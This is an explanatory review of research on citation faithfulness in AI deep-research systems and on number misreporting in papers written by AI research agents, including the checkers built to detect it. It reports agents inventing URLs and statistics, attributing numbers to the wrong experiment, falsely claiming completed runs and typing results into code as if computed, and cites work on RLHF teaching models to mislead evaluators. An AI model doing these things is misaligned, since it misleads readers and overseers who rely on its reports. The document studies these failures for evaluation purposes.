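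The test was strict, failing a citation if the page contradicted the facts, did not mention them or left the judge uncertain. The software also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences without their own link, although it may have been there to support only the last one. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing between 50 and 100 of its verdicts by hand. The percentages are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a reader would be misled.

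They also found that the companies whose models cited more had lower accuracy. This is weak evidence because it covers only three companies. Google's models, which were in the middle for citations, were also no more accurate on average than OpenAI's. A direct experiment by Onweller and colleagues is more informative. They limited how many tool calls, such as searches, two models could make per question. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of confirmed facts fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, even though the links still worked and the pages were still on topic.

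Onweller and colleagues suspect that a model with many passages to combine mixes up which fact came from which page. This fits Hirsch and colleagues' findings on summaries of several documents. But a model that can search only twice may also state only a few simple facts, which are easier to cite correctly. GPT-5.4's decline was also uneven, dropping to 46% by 10 calls, slipping only to 37% by 100, and then falling to 17% at 150. The last drop in particular needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

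### Web addresses that never existed

Agents that cite web pages can also invent the addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected the links that ten systems produced for research questions. They counted an address as fabricated if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this definition, 3% to 13% of the addresses were fabricated. Some of these may once have worked, because a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it would also count as fabricated.

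Google's deep research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%. Although 10.1% of its links were dead, most of those had once led to real pages. A reader can still check a claim against an archived copy of a vanished page, but no such copy exists for an invented address.

These systems date from 2024 and 2025, and the problem has since become smaller and easier to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program to test links during writing, and the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) had seven newer agents each search five times for old papers on a heart muscle protein. Five of the agents, including those based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cited no invented papers.

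### Do stronger models give more verifiable citations?

Some people argue that smarter models make citations more convincing without making them more verifiable. The progress on dead links gives this view some support. A reader who finds a dead link has reason to doubt the sentence, and perhaps the whole report. If search removes the dead links but the other errors stay, the report looks more reliable and the reader has less reason to check it. Jeong hypothesizes that a real paper cited for the wrong claim may therefore do more harm than an obvious fake.

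Training may add to the problem, since companies train models partly on human approval and people can approve of an answer because it sounds right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that such training can make a model better at convincing evaluators without making it more often correct. That study predates today's research agents. A newer one, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), concerns models that do not report a source as written. When documents in an official style made claims that conflicted with what the model would normally say, Claude Sonnet failed to report about one in three of them accurately. When it reasoned step by step first, the share it reported accurately fell to 10.3%, often because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. The documents were chosen to provoke this kind of conflict.

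In Jeong's results, GLM-5.1 was the best of the three models at answering the hardest questions and the worst at citing, while DeepSeek-V4 was the worst at answering them and the best at citing. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results show that the model that answers best is not always the one that cites best.

Other results, however, suggest that systems that write better reports also support them with better evidence. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored reports from nine deep research systems in the autumn of 2026 on several qualities, including the strength of their evidence. For evidence, OpenAI's agent based on GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100, Anthropic's based on Claude Opus 5 scored 70, and Google's based on Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. The systems ranked in the same order for evidence as for overall quality, which would not be expected if the better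 systems merely sounded better. However, the evidence score makes up 30% of the overall score, so some agreement was built in. The evidence score also combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the report, and the scoring software agreed with people about which of two reports had better evidence only 59% of the time. Most of the team works at Meituan, whose own system came second.

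Stronger models also invented less in Hirsch and colleagues' tests. TrajectoryKit, a system that runs entirely on a small model, often attached a made-up statistic to a real source. Only 7.1% of its sentences had adequate citations, compared with 58.7% for AI-Q. Yet its reports scored about as well for overall quality as those of MS-Agent, which reached 28.5%, so even a weak model's report can look better than its citations warrant. Rao and colleagues found a similar difference between models when they tested their link checker. GPT-5.1 replaced the addresses that the program flagged, while the much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing the same ones.

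An ideal test of whether newer models produce better citations would run successive versions of a model in the same software on the same questions. Onweller and colleagues' results allow three such comparisons.

| Earlier and later version | Facts confirmed, earlier version | Facts confirmed, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 76.8% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 51.8% | 58.7% |
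| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 47.7% |

Two of the three became less accurate in their later versions. If those versions ran more searches, the extra searching, rather than a loss of skill, could explain the drop. Either way, newer models didn't reliably cite better. These models are well behind the best of December 2026, and small steps between versions are weak evidence of what a larger jump would do.

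In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 59 for evidence and GPT-6 scored 86, but the gap may not be due to the models alone. GPT-5.5 ran in GPT Researcher, an open-source program, and GPT-6 ran in OpenAI's own product. The software around a model can make at least as big a difference. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 in August 2025 both as an ordinary search assistant and as a deep research agent. No listed source supported 58.9% of its relevant statements as a search assistant, compared with 12.5% as a deep research agent. Its citations pointed to a supporting source 31.4% of the time as a search assistant and 79.1% of the time as a deep research agent.

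Singha Roy and colleagues looked at a subtler failure in models from the second half of 2026. In what they call smoothing, a report draws a firmer or broader conclusion than its sources allow. One report stated that a technique for training a model across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of their data being too different. In the cited papers, the technique reduces the problem, but performance still gets worse as the differences grow. Checking facts one at a time can miss this because each source supports part of the conclusion.

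On one set of research questions, they found material smoothing in 27% of the conclusions by Sol, another version of GPT-5.6, and 29% of those by Luna. The share was 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true shares may be lower, because a human annotator who reviewed conclusions that the software had flagged at this level agreed with the software on 62% of them.

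In the same study, Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents the models had cited and instructed them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone had nearly as large an effect. The models were evidently able to write more careful conclusions than they did in ordinary use.

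The claim that smarter models are no more verifiable is therefore too strong. More capable models invent less and use tools better to check their work. But a new version can cite worse than the one it replaces, and a developer who lets a model cite pages it has not opened loses much of the benefit. The remaining errors also take longer to find. A reader can check a suspicious web address in seconds, but detecting smoothing may require reading several papers and noticing what the report left out.

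### Why a correct answer still needs its source

The vaccine example illustrates Rasheed and colleagues' reply that a reader needs to know the source even when the model is right. The 91% figure was roughly right, but a doctor who wanted to use it would still need to know how long the trial had followed its participants, how old they were and which variants of the virus were circulating. The eye study contains none of this information, and a more accurate model that gave the same figure and link would not help the doctor.

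Accurate answers can't replace working links. Better models may provide those links, since finding the right source for a sentence is a skill that can improve. But even a link that supports the claim doesn't necessarily show how the model arrived at its answer.

A report whose links are all good can still omit relevant papers that the agent never found. In the search for papers on the heart muscle protein, most of the agents invented nothing, but even the best one missed about half of the references in a list compiled by experts. A reader could have confirmed every citation in its report without learning that the missing papers existed.

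## Sources cited and sources used: the ProvenAI measurements

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and gives it two documents. One states that Berlin is the capital, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. The reader would see the same text whether the model took the answer from that document or produced it from its training and then cited a document that agreed.

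*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the model received the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the model to make it. The paper calls a citation "post-rationalized" if the model already had its answer and then looked for a document to match. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it caused the model to make it. Anyone with both texts can check whether a source supports a statement, and the result doesn't depend on which model wrote it, but whether the source contributed depends on what happened inside the particular model when it generated the statement.

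Systems that look for sources after finishing an answer produce unfaithful citations by design. Developers may still have reasons to build them. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with citing during writing and found a trade-off between coverage and correctness.

Citing during writing doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and supplied either a sentence with the answer or an irrelevant one. By copying internal activity from one run into the other, they located the components that determine whether the model adds a citation. These components relied heavily on whether the same name, here Uganda, appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the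 answer mattered less than they had expected. When they amplified the components by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, while the accuracy of its answers barely changed. Citing and answering seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this model and for questions about a single fact.

### How ProvenAI estimates influence

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes software that measures citation and influence separately. Faizan and Alharthi tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer. Removing duplicates left a collection of 509,300 passages. For each of 7,405 questions, the software retrieved ten passages, and a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote an answer citing up to two of them.

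The software takes three measurements:

- **Answer correctness** compares the answer with the reference answer.
- **Citation fidelity** compares the titles of the cited articles with those the annotators marked. The score combines precision P, the share of cited titles that are right, with recall R, the share of right titles that the model cited, as 2PR/(P + R). A model that cites one right article and one wrong one, when it needed two, scores 0.5.
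- **Influence** shows how much the output changes when the software removes one passage and asks the question again.

Ideally, the influence measurement would use the model's probabilities. Before writing each word, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and removing an influential passage should shift these probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of the shift and is zero when the probabilities stay the same. If p(w) is the probability of word w with all the passages and p′(w) is its probability with one removed, the divergence is the sum over all words of p(w) × ln(p(w)/p′(w)).

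Suppose a model gives "yes" a 90% probability and "no" 10%, and that removing a passage changes these to 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. (Faizan and Alharthi use the same probabilities but print 0.092, apparently by mistake.) A model that always picks the most likely word would write "yes" both times, so the text wouldn't show that the passage had affected the probabilities.

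Faizan and Alharthi's setup did not give them these probabilities, so they compared the texts instead:

influence = 0.8 × (change in answer) + 0.2 × (change in citations)

The change in the answer is the number of distinct words that appear in only one of the two answers, divided by the number that appear in either. ProvenAI calculates the change in citations the same way. A score of 0 means the two outputs have the same distinct words or citations, and 1 means they have none in common.

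ProvenAI proves a link between this practical measure and the ideal one. Suppose the model always gives its preferred word a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is less than ½. If removing a passage changes the answer, the divergence at the first changed word is at least 2(½ − ε)², because the original word's probability has fallen from at least 1 − ε to at most ½, now that another word has overtaken it. With ε = 0.1, the minimum is 0.32. The reverse does not hold, as the yes/no example shows, so an unchanged answer can't prove that a passage had no influence.

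The proof also doesn't show that a changed answer differs in meaning. "Both men were American" and "Yes, they share a nationality" have no words in common, so the formula would record the largest possible change.

### A clean citation audit with seven uncited influences

Over the full set of questions, the model answered 53.53% correctly, and its mean citation fidelity was 71.55%. Good citations and correct answers can occur without each other, as Faizan and Alharthi argue, but the 18-point difference they point to is weak evidence of this, because one figure is the share of correct answers and the other is an average overlap between lists of titles. A matching title also doesn't show that the cited passage supports the sentence.

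Neither figure measures influence. Faizan and Alharthi turned off the influence test for the full run because it would have required about eleven runs per question instead of one. Their evidence of a gap between citation and influence comes from one worked example, the question "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?"

The model correctly identified both filmmakers as American and cited the right two articles, so its citation score was perfect. The software then removed each of the ten passages in turn.

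| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages | 1 | 1 |
| Uncited passages | 7 | 1 |

Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers made the model more likely to settle on "American". That could be true, but the scoring makes the result hard to interpret. The threshold is normally the median score for the question, so the software labels at least half of the passages influential almost regardless of how much they affected the output. The ten passages in this example also had a mean score of 0.97 out of a possible 1, so none can have scored below about 0.65. Removing even the cited passage with "weak" influence therefore changed the output a great deal.

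If removing almost any passage replaces nearly all the words in the answer, the small model may just phrase its answer differently whenever its input changes. The example shows that a citation audit and a removal test can disagree, but it is weak evidence that seven uncited sources affected the content of the answer.

An earlier method, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), avoids the problem of rewording. It removes random groups of sentences, measures how the probability of the original statement changes, and fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight for its effect. In one case, 32 random removals were enough to estimate the weights of 98 sentences.

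Removal has a more basic limitation. If two passages both state that Ed Wood was American, removing one leaves the model with the other, and it may also remember the fact. Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could identify whether an answer came from the passages or from memory. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it did no better than chance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite for a different task, ranking sources by their influence.

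### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues had tested faithfulness on a larger scale by adding text instead of removing it. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. The model answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, typically two to four tokens (words or parts of words) long, added it to a different document and asked again. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" gives no reason to cite that document, so they treated a new citation to it as a sign of post-rationalization.

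In 63% to 70% of cases, the model made the same statement again. In those cases, it cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the answer had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues summarize this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57%" of citations. That wording overstates the result, since the experiment measured how often the model cited a document containing a planted phrase, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

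Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

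With relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 14.0% of cases on the question set that Wallat and colleagues had used, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and only 2.9% on a set based on web text. The difference from 57% could come from the model, the choice of phrase or the scoring. Khan and Bhuyan's scoring counted every case, including those where the planted phrase did not reappear.

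They also added a control without planted words. When they planted words in passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, and counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the rate was 79% to 90%. Without the planted words it was 100%, so the planted words did not cause the high rate. When they counted only citations in the sentence in question, the rate was 11% to 20%.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation of their results. The planted passage contains the words of the answer, so the model may be following an instruction to cite the passages it was given.

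Abbas and colleagues' experiment with altered facts, described earlier, avoids this ambiguity because the passages no longer contain the answer the model gives from memory. But how often the model answers from memory depends on how plausible the false value is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when they moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the lower figure is probably closer to the rate of unfaithfulness in ordinary use. The first version of their test also left the original dates visible in the passage titles, which roughly doubled the rates.

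The model usually used the passages even when it had an answer in memory. In 191 of the 220 cases where it could produce the original value without any passages, it followed the altered passage.

It is unclear whether better models will cite more faithfully. The increase with model size that Abbas and colleagues found may mean only that larger models have memorized more. But the largest Qwen model tested, with 14 billion parameters, flagged the tampering in about a quarter of cases. For example, it reported that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, as the altered passages stated, and added that the date might be an error. A reader learns more from that answer than from one that gives either the altered or the original date without comment.

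Training models to give correct answers doesn't seem to make them cite more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The experiment could reliably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points. The agents were given fixed passages instead of searching for themselves. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026.

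### When a checker needs to know

A reader who opens a credible paper and finds the cited claim there can rely on the paper even if the model got the claim elsewhere. Human authors also learn facts in lectures and look up a paper to cite afterwards. The published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) argues that readers should be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its source, and that this requires the model to have used the source. That argument is stronger for readers who can't judge the paper themselves, such as a patient faced with a pharmacology paper, because they have to trust the process that selected it.

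An unfaithful citation can still hide what an answer depends on. Suppose a model takes a figure from a manufacturer's press release and cites an independent trial that happens to agree. If the press release turns out to be wrong, nobody can tell which other answers relied on it. Faizan and Alharthi also point out that an attacker could influence an answer by getting certain pages retrieved, even if the answer never cites them.

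Commercial systems often visit more pages than they cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed logs of about 14,000 answers from the spring of 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models typically visited about ten relevant pages and cited three to four. The logs recorded no page visits for 34% of answers from Google's Gemini and 24% from OpenAI's GPT-4o, although all the systems were in search mode. The logs may be incomplete, and a visited page may not have influenced the answer.

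Uncited pages may also contain contrary evidence. Suppose a search returns ten studies of a drug, six finding a benefit and four finding none. A model that learned in training that the drug works could cite three of the six, and each citation would pass a check. Faithful citations might not prevent this, since a model could read all ten studies and cite only the favorable ones.

The most practical loss for a checker is the ability to predict how the system will behave on other questions. Suppose a hospital corrects a dose in its guidelines. A model that reads the guidelines will give the new dose, while a model that answers from memory may give the old one and cite the corrected page. Before the correction, both models would have passed every check. A reviewer who confirms 100 well-known facts therefore learns little about how the system handles a correction or a surprising new result.

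Software might miss the conflict that a person would see on opening the corrected page. In Abbas and colleagues' test of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the value given in the answer. Yet a standard automated checker gave these answers a higher average support score than answers that followed the passages.

All of these tests require access to the system, so a reader who has only the finished report can't run them. Changing a number in a document and asking again is a good way to sample the system's behavior before relying on it. Labeling individual citations as unfaithful is not yet practical, since at best 45% of the flags from Abbas and colleagues' detector were correct.

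A list of everything the system retrieved, cited or not, is much easier to provide. Strauss and colleagues want companies to disclose such logs, and Faizan and Alharthi put them first among the records they recommend keeping for each claim. With this list, a checker could find the four unfavorable drug studies without working out which of the ten had influenced the model.

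## Numbers from the wrong experiment: papers written by AI research agents

An AI research agent runs its own experiments, so the evidence for most of the numbers in its papers is in its own files rather than in the literature. The agent's code saves results to logs and tables, and a language model then writes sentences about them. The model can misreport a number at this step even if the experiment ran properly. A reader who has only the finished paper can rarely notice the error, because 0.9992 looks the same whether it belongs to the new method or to the older method used for comparison.

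### The AI Scientist and other early agents

The best-known early agent was The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced in 2024. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the agent a small program for recommending films and asked it to find ways to save energy. Five of its 12 experiments never ran, because it could not fix its coding errors. The other seven led to papers costing about $6 each, and four of these papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

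One paper described its algorithm as energy-efficient, although training time had fallen only from 116 seconds to 115 and memory use had risen. Another experiment tested a way of evaluating models that needs less computation than the standard procedure. The agent planned to compare four settings but used the same one in every run, and it never reran the standard procedure for comparison. The new procedure appeared to perform better than the standard one, which Beel and colleagues say its design makes impossible.

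The evaluation used one small dataset and a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and agents have since become much better at getting experiments to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering for two research projects without human help. The researchers who had written their own papers on the same questions still rejected both results.

An experiment can run successfully and still produce a number for the wrong data. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two agents a made-up classification task and flipped some of the labels at random. With 20% of the test labels wrong, even a perfect method should score about 80%. In two such runs, the second version of The AI Scientist reported 100%. It had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and its papers did not always mention this. The 100%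 may well have been a real result, but on an easier test than the one the researchers had set.

### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

A much larger collection of agent-written papers appeared in October 2026, together with the files behind them. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One scientist asked how much hardware noise a quantum computing method could tolerate before its output failed. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems.

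The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the conditions that the follow-up had to meet. They had no time limit and could return to unfinished work up to five times. Their initial instructions required every number in their paper to trace to a log entry.

A language model, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times. The grading included an integrity check with about 18 criteria per paper, such as whether the reported numbers match the recorded ones and whether the code does what the paper describes. A paper had to meet every criterion to pass, and 21 of the 135 did.

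| Agent | Papers that passed (of 15) | Share of integrity criteria met | Papers with numbers that contradict the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 |
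| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 |

Even if a paper may miss up to a tenth of the criteria, none from the bottom six agents passes, while the top three agents have 13, nine and nine passing papers. Better models clearly help, since Claude Opus 5.5 had four papers pass where Opus 5 had none, and GPT-6 Astra had nearly twice as many pass as GPT-5.6 Sol. But passing the integrity check did not make a paper good. When Lee and colleagues added the requirements for completeness and the scientists' own conditions for success, no paper met all of the requirements.

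The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 submissions, numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. Only two submissions contained results that the agent had typed into the code and presented as computed.

Some false claims began as programming mistakes. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script included only one setting. The agent then built a completeness check from the list in the same script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on this check in later reviews and missed the gap there too.

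### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

An integrity failure does not show whether an agent made a number up or copied a real one from the wrong place. To find out, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues hand-labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026). Forty-five were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Another 158 were traceable, meaning that a result file gave that value for the quantity the paper described.

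That left 53 unsupported numbers. For 47 of them, the value was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The other six had no source in the files. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that looked easy to trace. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed.

| What the paper reported | Where the value occurs in the files |
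|---|---|
| Error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The result of the baseline method |
| Average error over three runs | The error of a single run |
| Error of 0.144 for the control | The error of a different version of the method |
| A 1.57-fold increase in quantum operations | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

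Automatically searching the agent's files for a reported value fails to catch misattributed numbers, because those numbers are in the files. In the labeled samples, this search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It is almost as poor at catching invented numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed reported numbers by seven units in the last digit to ensure they were wrong, and still found 88% of the altered values somewhere in the files. An agent's files contain so many numbers that a two- or three-digit value often appears by chance.

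This makes the 81% less certain than it looks. An invented number will probably match a value somewhere in the agent's files by coincidence, and a person labeling it may then count it as misattributed. The 1.57 in the table looks like an example, since an agent is unlikely to have mistaken a time in seconds for a count of operations. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues found only a few matches to unrelated lines. Most of the patterns they describe involve more closely related values, such as a baseline's result reported as the new method's, and chance would produce those much less often. Misattribution is probably still the main problem, but more than a fifth of the unsupported numbers could be inventions. The six numbers without a source are not necessarily inventions, since some came from earlier literature and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

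The finding also applies only to numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, because the study left out whole numbers. Some of the plainest false statements in these papers involve whole numbers. According to the judge's notes, one paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

A misattributed number can mislead a reader as much as an invented one, but it is easier to correct because the right value is often in the same files. It is also weaker evidence against the rest of the paper, because an agent that copied from the wrong row did at least run the experiment. People make reporting errors too. Statcheck, a program that recalculates the statistics in psychology papers, found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers it examined.

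### How the checker traces a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to identify which result a number in a paper came from. The program, which does not use a language model, extracts every eligible number with at least two significant digits, along with its context. The context is the surrounding 160 characters for a number in a sentence, or the row label, column heading and caption for a number in a table.

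The program looks for evidence only in files that the agent's code wrote, such as logs and tables of results. It ignores the paper's text, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in the agent's prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it. It then applies three tests.

**Rounding.** A recorded value matches if it rounds to the reported one. For a reported 0.8749, any recorded value from 0.87485 to 0.87495 matches. The program also matches a percentage with the equivalent decimal, so 8.04% matches 0.0804. The simple search described above uses only this first test.

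**Overlap of contexts.** For each match, the program compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the value in the file, including the file's name:

overlap = shared words / √(words in either context × words in the paper's context)

In a made-up example, the paper's context has nine distinct words, the label in the file has ten, and they share three. Together they have 16 distinct words, so the overlap is 3/√(16 × 9), or 0.25. With only one shared word, it would be about 0.08. The program keeps the highest score among the matches and requires it to be at least 0.12. It leaves out large blocks of raw data at this stage because a summary figure in a paper rarely comes from one.

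**Decoys.** A file full of similar results with similar labels could produce a good overlap for almost any value. The program therefore repeats the search with ten false values, which differ from the real one by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last digit, up and down. For 0.8749, these run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. If k of the ten decoys score at least as high as the reported value, then

p = (1 + k)/11

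When no decoy scores as high as the real value, p is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is below the program's limit of 0.1. If one does, p rises to 2/11, or about 0.18, and the number fails. Because p only reflects how the real value ranks against its neighbors, 1/11 does not mean a 9% chance that the number is wrong.

A number that passes all three tests is "certified". A number is "unattributed" if the program finds a match but can't tie it to the claim, and "untraced" if the program finds no match outside the raw data.

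In one of two examples from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a paper reported that the half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two recorded values matched, and the better match was 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". Its overlap was 0.38 and no decoy scored as high, so the program certified the number. The people labeling the sample agreed that the number was traceable.

The other paper gave 0.1000 as the result of one version of its method. The files contained 24 matching values, so a simple search would have accepted the number. But the value with the best overlap was a configuration setting the agent had chosen before the experiment. Its overlap score was 0.11, just under the threshold, so the program left the number unattributed. The people labeling the number agreed that the value came from the wrong source.

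The second example is close to the threshold, and slightly different wording in the file would have reversed the verdict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the threshold before labeling anything, so they did not adjust it to get this case right.

### What a certificate is worth

Of the 211 labeled numbers that were results, the program certified 85, and 78 of these were traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). On papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. The context test is the main check against misattribution, and the decoys guard against invented values. With all three tests, the program certified only 1.3% of the deliberately wrong numbers.

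However, the program certifies only about 23% of the results in a typical paper. Out of 100 results, it would certify about 23, perhaps two of them wrongly, and a person would still have to look at the other 77.

A reader can't treat those 77 as suspect either, because 80 of the 126 labeled numbers that the program did not certify were also traceable. Among 37 such misses examined in detail, the program had found the right entry 13 times but scored it just below the threshold, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and their descriptions diluted the overlap. In six cases, neighboring values in a dense table matched equally well. In the other 18, a wrong entry, often a log line, scored higher than the correct one. A journal that rejected papers over uncertified numbers would therefore penalize many agents and their users for correct reporting.

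The labels also have weaknesses. Both labelers belonged to the research team, though neither saw the program's verdicts. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labeled, but only after one of them revised four labels that conflicted with the written rules. When that labeler relabeled 20 earlier numbers, only 75% of the labels matched the originals.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the program on the wider benchmark and got usable results for 99 submissions. The program certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how traceable the numbers are, because in the labeled sample the program recognized about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents.

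That comparison is weaker than it looks because the sampling plan aimed for a fixed share of certified numbers, about 40%, whichever agent had written the paper. This would make the recognition rates look similar even if they differed. The program also certifies 76% of Astra's numbers, so it cannot be missing half of the traceable ones, and part of the gap must come from labels that are easier to match. Clear labels help a human checker too, but they don't make the numbers correct. The figure for Astra also comes from only four papers.

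The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as Sol's, but the program certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applies only two or three criteria about traceable numbers to each paper, so it may check little beyond the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable but were in crowded sentences, while others appeared in no file.

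### Language models as checkers

A language model can do the same job without counting words. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labeling guide, the context of each number and the three best matches from the files. They compared the model with their program on 129 numbers that they had not used to tune any method.

| Checker | Numbers accepted | Accepted numbers that were traceable | Share of all traceable numbers found |
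|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Both agree | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

By these measures the model looks like the better tool, since its acceptances were correct as often as the program's and it found nearly all the traceable numbers. But over the full labeled sample, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them real values from the wrong source, while the program accepted seven. This difference would matter more in a paper with more unsupported results. If half were unsupported, the same error rates would make about 73% of the model's acceptances correct, compared with 79% of the program's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the program certify what it can and using the model to sort the remaining numbers for human review.

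The model saw only three candidate entries and could not open the files, so the test probably understates what current models can do. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well models find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The best models caught about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and 99% in July 2026. A detection rate doesn't show how many correct statements a checker would also flag.

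The integrity check in *Into the Unknown* also depends on a model's judgment, and that model, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent that did best. The scientists who proposed the problems reviewed some of the papers, but Lee and colleagues asked them about scientific merit, not whether the numbers matched the logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria.

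The second judge passed 12 of the 30 papers, twice as many as the first. It passed seven that the first judge had failed and failed one that the first had passed. The two agreed on 81% of the individual integrity criteria, but a paper fails if it misses even one, so small differences between judges can change many verdicts. Papers that had passed the first time were overrepresented among the 30, so doubling the 21 would not give a sound estimate of how many of the 135 would pass under the second judge.

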